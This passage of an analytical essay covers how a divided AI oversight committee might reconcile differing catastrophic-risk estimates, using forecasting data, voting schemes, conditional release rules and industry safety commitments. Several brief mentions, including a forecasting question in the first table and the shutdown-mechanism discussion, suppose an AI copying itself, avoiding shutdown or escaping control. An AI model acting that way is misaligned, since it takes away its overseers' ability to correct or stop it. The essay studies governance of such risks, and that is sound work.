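*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two people who reason perfectly, start from the same prior beliefs and know each other's conclusions must assign an event the same probability. The article expresses doubt that real people share the same priors, and Rosenberg and colleagues found signs that these participants did not. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants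 started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A committee does not address these differences by exchanging facts about a model.

### Which questions divided the camps

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 "cruxes", questions that would eventually be settled, usually by 2030, and whose answers might change someone's estimate. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. A good crux needs both a large effect on the estimate and a real chance of being answered either way. A question about a shocking event that nobody expects changes estimates little on average, because the event probably won't happen. The table gives the median answers to five of the forecasting questions.

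| Development by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned estimate of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptical estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Leading alignment researchers revise their view of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters revise their view of the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
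| Technology that could cause extinction is expected | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Major powers declare war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

The concerned participants would learn most from evidence about progress in making AI safe, and the sceptics from evidence about lethal technology and demonstrations of harmful behaviour. A change of mind among people they already trusted would sway both camps. Several popular topics, such as whether AI would speed up economic growth, would not have changed the view of the median member of either camp.

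The question about copying and avoiding shutdown was among those that most reduced disagreement between the camps, yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that answering it would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but the sceptics gave such a finding a 1% chance. The same proportional rise would bring the committee's sceptics to the break-even point.

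Members with low estimates of the risk are bound to look stubborn. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by likelihood. If it doesn't, they should change it now. A sceptic on the committee at 0.01% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 0.1%. A concerned member at 5% can expect up to a 95% chance of falling to 0.1% or below, given a decisive enough test. So if testing works, both camps should expect most of those who change their minds to be concerned members who have been reassured. If the sceptics' estimates don't change for a year, the chair cannot conclude that they are ignoring the evidence.

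The study covered the rest of the century, whereas the committee has to decide about one model. Tests are much more directly relevant to whether a particular model will help criminals or escape its operators, so near-term evidence should reduce disagreement more on the committee than it did in the study.

### What has happened since 2023

Some of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. By mid-2025, AI progress had exceeded most expectations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given 2.3%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated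 it*, scored predictions for a later 18-month period. Superforecasters and the public had again underestimated progress the most, while experts had done better but also underestimated it.

Across all 38 resolved questions, including those on energy and weapons, the concerned and sceptical camps were about equally accurate. The institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of long-term risk. A sceptic's wrong forecast about a mathematics contest is some evidence against their picture of AI, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will kill people.

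Superforecasters have since largely caught up with experts on the pace and importance of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, which halved the gap in nine months. If AI comes to outperform most professionals at desk work this century, the median expert expects the panel to recognise it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Because the survey involves no debate, these shifts were probably mostly a response to events.

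The groups also largely agree about smaller-scale harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI is to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures are not comparable with the 20% and 0.12% from 2023, because the question is broader and the experts were not selected for their concern about AI.

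The fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress suggests a better crux than most of those tried in 2023. The earlier questions about capabilities were narrow, such as whether AI could write a popular app. A broader scenario, in which AI matches the best humans at both mental and physical work, changes people's estimates much more, but a committee can't wait to see whether it happens before voting.

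### Why a committee cannot simply average

If argument does not bring the estimates together, the committee could combine them with a formula. The arithmetic mean of the study's final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, which is half the higher estimate but 84 times the lower one. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%, which differs from each estimate by a factor of 13.

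Someone who thinks that one camp is exactly right, and that each is equally likely to be the right one, should use the arithmetic mean, because a 50% chance of a 20% risk already makes the overall risk at least 10%. Someone who thinks that both camps have made errors, and that either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, has more reason to use the geometric mean. The evidence about AI does not show which of these views is correct.

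On the seven-member committee, the choice can decide the vote. Put the seventh member at 0.08%, and consider three formulas.

| Formula | Combined estimate | If release saves 1,000 lives (break-even 0.1%) | If release saves 10,000 lives (break-even 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% | Hold back | Hold back |
| Geometric mean | 0.19% | Hold back | Release |
| Median | 0.08% | Release | Release |

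The median is the seventh member's estimate, so using it is the same as simple majority rule. Using the arithmetic mean gives the concerned camp most of what it wants, whatever the other four members think. A committee that writes a formula into its rules is therefore setting a policy on caution, and it should debate the formula as a policy.

Formulas also give members a reason to exaggerate. If one concerned member reported 50% instead of 5%, the arithmetic mean would rise from 2.2% to 8.6%, while a sceptic who reported zero would hardly change it. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low reports. If a single sceptic reported one in a billion, the lowest estimate at the start of the 2023 study, it would fall from 0.19% to 0.04%, below the first break-even point. A report of zero would make the committee's estimate zero. Exaggeration in either direction has little effect on the median,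 but the median doesn't reflect how far apart the camps are.

Pooling improves ordinary forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that an analysis of about a million forecasting questions and contracts found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. The committee also cannot give more weight to members with good records, because in the tournament those records were not associated with any particular view of long-term risk.

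AI models also disagree about the risk, so using them as forecasters still requires someone to choose how to combine their answers. In September 2026, the dashboard of AI-generated forecasts described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) showed a 6% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050, compared with the experts' 2%. The institute got the 6% figure by taking the median of four models' forecasts, which ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A committee deciding on a release mostly needs conditional forecasts, such as how the danger would change if the company removed a safeguard.

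### When discussion pushes people apart

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned that talking can make disagreement worse. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), he collected evidence that people who discuss a question with others who lean the same way usually end up leaning further that way. They hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and many like to be seen as leaning slightly further than the rest of their group.

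In 2005, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested how discussion among like-minded people changes their views. They put about 60 people in Colorado into ten small groups, with liberals from Boulder in some and conservatives from Colorado Springs in the others. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were generally more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their anonymous answers, and members of the same group differed less from one another.

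The equivalent on an oversight body is one camp meeting privately before the joint meeting. Three concerned members who talk beforehand may arrive more worried than any of them was alone, and sceptics can become complacent in the same way. A joint meeting is some protection, but the whole body can also shift towards a more extreme view. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that collaboration between institutions may reduce groupthink by exposing people to outside views, or increase it if the institutions start to see themselves as one large group. An oversight body that meets monthly with the same company's staff runs that risk.

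Groups that contain both sides behave differently. In a 1978 experiment that Sunstein cites, Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein built groups of six from two opposed subgroups of three, which is close to the make-up of the seven-member committee. Discussion moved the subgroups towards each other, most on obscure matters of fact, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on familiar public controversies, such as the death penalty. How far discussion brings a body's members together on AI may therefore depend on whether they see the question as a matter of fact or as a public controversy.

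Bristow and colleagues worry that AI is turning into a cause. They argue that when people sort themselves into fixed camps, it becomes easier to stereotype opponents and there are fewer "surprising validators", people who lend credibility to a view that their own side usually rejects. A sceptic who calls a particular test result alarming will persuade colleagues in a way that no concerned member could.

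### America in One Room

The strongest evidence that discussion can reduce polarisation comes from deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to learn about and discuss the issues, then survey them again. Participants get briefing papers that advocates on different sides have checked for balance. Trained moderators run small mixed groups, which put questions to competing experts. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and they give their final opinions in confidential questionnaires.

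Fishkin and colleagues gathered 523 registered voters near Dallas in September 2019 for "America in One Room", a long weekend on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided the parties most sharply. The share of participating Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US fell from 79% to 40%. Participants also felt noticeably warmer towards the other party. In a 2022 analysis of 21 deliberative polls, Robert Luskin and colleagues found no general tendency for small groups to move towards extremes.

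The control group makes it hard to attribute these changes to the news, which is an advantage over the 2023 study of AI risk. But the voters received briefings, moderators, experts and discussion partners with mixed views all at once, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. The voters also made no binding decision, so they could soften on immigration without the risk a committee member faces of letting the other camp win.

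### A mediator made of software

Software can now do part of a moderator's work. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and published their results in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the statement that would win an election based on those predicted rankings, shows it to the group, collects their criticisms and drafts a revised version.

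The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the software's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before it. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of only restating the majority's view. The human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to write well, so the result does not show that the software is better than professional mediators.

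In an earlier experiment, in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for online chats, and had a language model suggest more considerate ways to phrase some of their messages. Participants had better conversations and showed more respect for the other side's right to its view, but they did not change their positions on guns.

On the seven-member committee, such software could draft a statement that everyone accepts, perhaps that the safeguards are promising and need more testing. That might help the members write a joint explanation after they vote. It might also hide that half of them put the risk at 500 times the other half's estimate, because software that searches for wording everyone likes will tend to find wording vague enough to cover both views. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so members cannot use it to find out whose figure is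 better supported. A body that oversees Google would also have to consider whether to let Google's software summarise its disagreements.

### Agreeing on what counts

Deliberation can succeed even when nobody changes sides. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer call agreement about how to treat a disagreement "meta-consensus", and in a 2006 article they distinguish three kinds. People may accept that the other side's values are legitimate, accept that its factual beliefs are credible enough to take seriously, or agree on which options to consider and how to compare them. People who agree in all three ways can still want opposite outcomes.

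The two camps on AI already agree on more than their risk estimates suggest. In the 2023 study, both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median estimate of the chance of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, was 40% in the concerned camp and 30% among the sceptics. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

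Optimists and pessimists in the institute's 2026 survey also shared some of their reasoning. Both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one occurred.

Meta-consensus can change a vote by removing cycles. The committee earlier cycled between holding a model back, offering server access and publishing the weights because six members cared about how widely to release the model, while the seventh cared about the company's control over it. If discussion persuades all seven that breadth of release is the main issue, their preferences line up on one scale and one option beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. In a 2013 study, List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean found that deliberative polls move people's rankings towards a single scale, mostly on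 issues that had received little public attention.

That can be a loss as well as a gain. The seventh member's worry about corporate power was reasonable, and a smooth discussion may have led the committee to set it aside. A chair can produce the same result without any deliberation by saying at the start that "the question is how much access to allow."

Members who agree on the considerations can still deadlock. If the seventh member now ranks publication first, servers second and holding back third, servers would beat holding back by four votes to three. Under a rule requiring five votes, the proposal still fails and the default stands. Agreement on the considerations also does not prevent the discursive dilemma, which arose among members who agreed completely on which two conditions mattered.

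Deliberation does give the committee a record that makes the vote easier to interpret and revisit. If the members agree that the release decision depends on whether the safeguards hold, a later failure reopens the question on terms both camps have accepted. The members could also make this trigger binding, as the next section describes.

### Committed experts

The changes among citizens may not carry over to an oversight body. Many members of an AI body have written books, built companies or raised money based on their opinions about AI, whereas few voters arrive at a deliberative poll with a published view on refugee policy. Discussion may also have the most effect when opinions are not yet firm, since both Vinokur and Burnstein's groups and List's polls changed least on much-debated public issues.

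Requiring board members to justify their views can make them more defensive. In a 1999 review of the research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. People who must justify a position they have already committed to tend to defend it. A member whom everyone knows as the board's sceptic is already committed in this way at every meeting.

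Scholars who have done research with their rivals give mixed accounts of whether it changed beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed participants in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of that last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. These are self-reports, and scholars who agree to work with a rival are probably more open-minded than most. Still, learning when each side is right could help a committee that sees many models, because the camps might come to agree that one type of model is harmless even if they never agree on the rest.

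The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that verbatim records of its meetings still existed and would become public after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to disagree openly with the chair's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later confirmed that newer members conformed more, but found that they also came better prepared, and judged that the quality of discussion improved overall. An oversight body could publish members' final reasons and keep the preceding discussion confidential for a time, which would preserve some of the pressure to prepare without immediately making every passing doubt public.

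Deliberation can still affect the result without moving committed members. Under simple majority, the seven-member committee's decision depends on the seventh member, who is the least committed and so the most like a participant in a deliberative poll. Under a five-vote rule, discussion has to move someone from one of the camps, which the 2023 study suggests will be rare.

### Running the discussion

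Members should write down their estimates privately before anyone speaks. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked people factual questions and let some of them see others' answers. The people who saw them became more confident, and their guesses grew more alike but no more accurate on the whole. Damon Centola and colleagues found in 2017 that exchanging estimates can improve a group's average when everyone has equal influence, but can make it worse when one person dominates. Collecting estimates first is therefore especially useful for a committee with a famous chair. A second private estimate after the discussion shows whether anyone changed their mind, and lets members do so without telling their camp.

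The person who runs the discussion should not have a vote. In both the 2023 study and the deliberative polls, outside moderators kept exchanges civil and made sure each side answered the other. Both camps most want to persuade the seventh member, who would otherwise be the obvious choice to moderate. An outsider could run the meeting while the seventh member still decides when the committee votes.

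Briefing papers need the same care, so each camp could choose half of them and have the right to attach a page of corrections to the other half. Field found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This doesn't show that sceptics would become concerned if they read more, because people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject. The sceptics in the 2023 study read a great deal without becoming alarmed.

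Discussion also tends to dwell on what everyone already knows. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups often miss the best option when the facts in its favour are scattered among their members. A simple remedy is to ask each member in turn for something the others are unlikely to have seen. The body could also replace some of the private meetings at which camps' positions harden with hour-long sessions that pair members from opposing camps. Each member would have to summarise the other's case to that person's satisfaction.

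Deliberation takes time, apart from any effect the voting threshold has on how long members talk. If the committee repeated the eight-week process before every release, its figures imply that the delay would lead to about 150 deaths each time the model turned out to be safe. Much of what the process produces, including the map of what would change each member's mind, stays useful from one model to the next. Koçak and colleagues argue that their software can give onlookers much the same map without months of meetings. A committee could hold the long argument once a year, when no release is pending, and spend the meeting before each vote on what is new about the model.

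## Trades and conditional agreements

Opposed camps can reach agreements even if their estimates of the risk never converge through discussion. Each can give way on the decisions it cares about less. They can also agree in advance how to respond to a test result, or support the same measure for different reasons.

### Storable votes

The simplest trade is an exchange of promises. The sceptics might vote for outside testing in January if the concerned members promise to support a wider release in March. But by March the testing is in place, and the concerned members can break their promise. The body can prevent this by combining the two proposals in one motion, but only if both are ready at the same time.

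Storable votes let members trade a vote now for an extra vote later, so nobody has to rely on another member's promise. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed them in *Storable Votes* (2002) for committees that meet regularly. A member who does not use a vote at one meeting can cast it as an extra vote at a later one. The side that casts more votes wins.

Suppose the seven-member committee has to decide on three new safeguards, and each member gets three votes to divide among the three decisions. The concerned members want all three safeguards. The sceptics oppose all three, and the seventh member always votes with them. The table shows how much each decision matters to a member on a scale from 0 to 10.

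| Proposal | Importance to each concerned member | Importance to each opponent | Ordinary vote | Storable votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 10 | 2 | Fails, 3 to 4 | Passes, 9 to 4 |
| Customer identity checks | 2 | 5 | Fails, 3 to 4 | Fails, 0 to 4 |
| Weekly misuse reports | 1 | 5 | Fails, 3 to 4 | Fails, 0 to 4 |

Under ordinary majority rule, the concerned camp loses all three decisions. With storable votes, its members cast all their votes on outside testing, the decision they care about most, while their opponents spread their votes evenly. The concerned camp therefore wins on outside testing and loses the other two decisions. If it makes sense to add up importance across members, the total for the decisions that members win rises from 48 points to 70.

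The four opponents have 12 votes to the concerned camp's nine, so they could defeat outside testing by putting ten votes on it. That would leave them only two votes for the other two proposals. If the concerned members guessed the plan, they could ignore outside testing and win both of the others. The majority therefore has to choose which proposals to defend. But if everyone cared most about outside testing and both sides put all their votes on it, the majority would win 12 to 9.

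Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, analysed groups with a fixed minority like this one. In their model, the minority wins only when it cares a lot about a decision and the majority cares little, so total welfare either falls slightly or rises. In their laboratory experiments, the frequency of minority wins and the total payoffs matched the theory.

Storable votes can help even if members don't work out the best strategy. The ideal number of votes to cast is hard to calculate because it depends on what everyone else will do at every later meeting. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that participants who simply cast more votes on the decisions worth more to them came very close to the predicted gains. But each participant knew what a decision was worth to them. On an AI committee, how much a decision matters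 depends on the risk estimates that the camps disagree about.

A test with real voters produced smaller but still favourable results. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues asked voters in Columbia University's 2006 student elections where they would use one extra vote, then simulated the outcomes (*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, 2008). When the minority felt especially strongly, it had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it did win, there was an 85% to 95% chance that total welfare rose.

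Casella's original analysis suggests that the method improves welfare if there are enough voters, preferences are not too polarised, or the votes cover a long enough series of decisions. A small committee split into two camps probably has to rely on a long series of decisions, for example by giving members a budget of votes for a whole year.

But a long series of decisions makes it easier for a minority to seize control suddenly. Suppose each member gets one vote a month, and the three sceptics save theirs all year while the other four members use theirs each month. In December the sceptics have 36 votes against four, enough to publish a model's weights over the majority's objections. Capping the number of votes a member can cast on one decision would reduce this danger, but it would also make it harder for the minority to win what it cares about most. The chair gains power too, because he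 or she can bring up a contentious proposal just after its opponents have used their votes.

### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, a member spends credits equal to the square of the number of votes they cast on a decision. One vote takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. Concentrating votes on one decision therefore uses up more of a member's budget than it does under storable votes.

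Suppose each member of the committee has nine credits to spend on the same three proposals. A concerned member who spends all nine on outside testing gets three votes, so the three concerned members have nine votes in total. An opponent who spends three credits on each proposal gets about 1.7 votes on each, so the four opponents have about 6.9 votes against outside testing. It still passes, but by a much narrower margin than the nine to four under storable votes.

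Each additional vote takes more credits than the last, which is meant to make members cast votes in proportion to how much they care. In the standard theory, by the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl, people buy votes with money, and the loss of welfare from imperfect decisions disappears as the electorate grows. That result offers little assurance to a committee of seven. Members of a camp can also save credits by coordinating. Three members who buy one vote each spend three credits in total, while one member would spend nine for the same three votes.

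In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a version of quadratic voting to rank bills competing for money, with 100 tokens for each member. The setting suited the method because there were many bills and the ranking was a guide to priorities, not a final decision.

Neither method suits a decision that outweighs all the others. If both camps give that much weight to publishing a powerful model's weights, every member spends their whole budget on it, and the side with four members wins as it would under majority rule. If only the concerned camp does, it can win by spending everything, even if it overestimates the danger. A member who thinks that one release could kill a million people will not give up that vote for any number of smaller victories. These methods are better for routine questions about testing, reporting and customer access, with irreversible decisions left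 to a separate rule.

### Why both camps can accept a test

A conditional rule is a decision, made in advance, to take a particular action if particular evidence appears. Disagreement about probabilities can give members a reason to agree on such a rule.

Suppose the committee plans to test whether the company's model can help someone build a biological weapon. The model fails if the test shows that it can. The concerned members put the probability of failure at 0.6, and the sceptics put it at 0.05. Someone proposes that the company pause the release if the model fails and go ahead if it passes.

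Suppose, for simplicity, that only a model that fails could cause the catastrophe. The concerned members put the overall risk at 5% and the chance of failure at 60%, which implies a risk of about 8.3% from a model that fails (5% divided by 0.6). The sceptics put the overall risk at 0.01% and the chance of failure at 5%, which implies a risk of 0.2%. Both figures are above the break-even point of 0.1%, so all six members would want a pause after a failure. All six would also accept a release after a pass, so they disagree only about which result to expect.

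| Policy | Net lives saved, according to concerned members | Net lives saved, according to sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the test | −49,000 | 900 |
| Hold back without the test | 0 | 0 |
| Release if the model passes, pause if it fails | 400 | 950 |

Each camp prefers the conditional rule to what it would have chosen without the test. The sceptics think the rule has only a 5% chance of blocking the release, while the concerned members think it has a 60% chance.

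A less accurate test would mainly affect the concerned members' support for the rule. If the chances of failure stayed the same, the test would have to catch at least 99.2% of the risk for a pass to bring their estimate down to the break-even point. They might accept a worse test if they expected to lose an ordinary vote. With a test that caught 90% of the risk, they would expect the rule to result in a net loss of 4,600 lives, compared with 49,000 if they lost the vote. The sceptics would support a pause after a failure even if the test caught only half of the risk.

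Negotiation researchers call this kind of deal a contingent contract. In a 1999 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended it for negotiators who disagree about the future. For instance, a television producer who expects a hit and a network that expects a flop can let the show's price depend on its ratings. Bazerman and Gillespie cautioned that both parties must be able to observe the outcome and enforce the deal.

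A network that loses such a bet pays the producer afterwards, but members worried about AI risk cannot collect anything after a catastrophe. A conditional rule therefore needs a trigger that occurs well before the harm.

### How if-then commitments have held up

AI companies adopted conditional rules in the form of if-then commitments. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed certain capability levels, such as being able to help create dangerous weapons (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks.

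Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on these commitments in 2025. In May, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which included software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold, but activated the safeguards as a precaution. In July, OpenAI applied its safeguards against biological misuse to ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution, without definite evidence that they were necessary.

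Both companies had loosened their terms shortly beforehand. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 with the new safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision. In April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

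Anthropic made a much larger change in 2026. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic declined to promise that it would follow the industry recommendations if other companies did not.

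Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had been slow to act, and some of the strictest security measures might be impossible for one company to implement.

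Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the subject closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments.

The argument about pausing alone is serious, but competitors existed in 2023 too. Anyone who had accepted the original policy instead of stricter limits lost much of what they had bargained for just as it might have started to matter. On this record, if-then commitments seem to work reasonably well when the required action is affordable. Anthropic built its third level of safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost, but it abandoned its commitment to pause before that had ever stopped a model.

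Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and since April the policy has explicitly allowed it to do so whenever it thinks this appropriate. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A voluntary pause may protect people just as well as a promised one, but a committee member cannot count on it when deciding what to concede.

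### Tests, triggers and amendments

A conditional rule gives a great deal of power to whoever runs the test. A company that runs its own test can choose an easy version or stop testing once it gets a reassuring result. Outside auditors are only a partial solution. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised the White House to each hire one by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair when a company picks and pays its own auditor.

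Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. The seven-member committee could go further by choosing its own evaluator and setting the method before anyone tests the model.

Vague triggers cause trouble even when everyone is honest. One threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would be met if AI compressed two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified five weeks later that it meant the rate of improvement. On a divided committee, each camp would have insisted on the reading that suited it.

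The rule also has to cover an unclear result. Suppose the sceptics put the chance of one at 30%. If an unclear result counts as a failure, they expect the rule to save 650 lives, fewer than the 900 they expect from releasing the model without a test, so they will reject the rule. If it counts as a pass, the concerned members may reject the rule, because a dangerous model could get through. A compromise is to hold the model back for a month after an unclear result and test it again. As long as the second test gives a clear answer, the possible delay lowers the number of lives the sceptics expect the rule to save by only about 25, to 925, which is still more than 900.

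Members become more tempted to amend a conditional rule as its trigger gets closer. A sceptic may have accepted the rule because a pause seemed unlikely. If early results suggest that the model will fail, and a competitor is about to release something similar, the sceptic has a new reason to want different terms. Requiring five votes for an amendment would help, as it does for other rules. The committee could also apply amendments only to models whose testing has not yet begun. It would still need a way to correct a test that turned out to be faulty, so it could allow exceptions by five votes, which would require the support of at least one concerned member.

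Making a pause conditional on competitors pausing too answers the objection to pausing alone, but it may mean that nobody pauses. Anthropic has promised to stay in line with its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If two companies each make such a promise, both can keep it by pausing together or by carrying on while each waits for evidence that the other has stopped. Someone has to verify what both are doing and set a date for them to pause together.

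### Agreement without shared reasons

Members can sometimes agree on an action without a bet or trade. In a 1995 article, Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept a particular result without agreeing on the principle behind it. For example, people can pass a law protecting an endangered species even if some support it because they think humans owe the species a duty, others because they value stable ecosystems, and others because the species might yield a medicine.

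Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. Some researchers emphasised AI's near-term harms, and others its long-term dangers. Stix and Maas thought that people might be exaggerating this divide, but argued that even if it was real, the two groups could still cooperate on selected policies that both wanted, without agreeing on which problem mattered most.

All seven members of the committee might vote to require a reliable way to shut the model down. The concerned members would want it in case the model escapes human control, and the sceptics in case a hacker or an ordinary software fault causes damage. The agreement could last for years without anyone changing their estimate of the risk.

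The agreement would give little guidance on new cases, however. If the company wants to let a partner run a copy of the model, the concerned members will think the shutdown requirement should cover the copy, because an escaped model is dangerous wherever it runs. The sceptics may think the partner can handle its own faults. Since the members never agreed on what the requirement was for, they cannot settle the question by appealing to its purpose.

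### The Paris Call and the White House accord

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, is an example of agreement among competitors. Its signatories include nine governments and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

The shutdown promise comes closest to Sunstein's idea. Developers commit to building mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. A company could want this because it fears losing control of a model or wants to limit its legal liability. But the declaration does not specify when a company must use the mechanism, which is what concerned and sceptical members are most likely to disagree about.

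The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that now allows very little outside testing could argue that it already complies. The signatories agreed on a reason, the need for trust and rigorous evaluation, but left open what each would do. This is the reverse of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without settling why.

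They also left a dispute about published weights unresolved. The developers acknowledge both the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards and the benefits of open-weight models, but make no specific promises. That probably made it easier for Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to sign alongside Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

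The White House accord of 29 September 2026 fits the idea better, because its signatories agreed on fairly specific steps while openly disagreeing about the reasons. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company would adopt internal controls, work with an outside auditor and set up a board committee to review the results. President Trump praised the industry's self-policing and promised the same day never to stifle the technology. Amodei, who also signed, warned that AI had "very real risks".

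At first the accord had no dates. In early December the companies accepted deadlines for most of these steps and agreed to aim for each company's independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can therefore check whether the companies have done what they promised, even though the signatories never agreed on how dangerous AI is.

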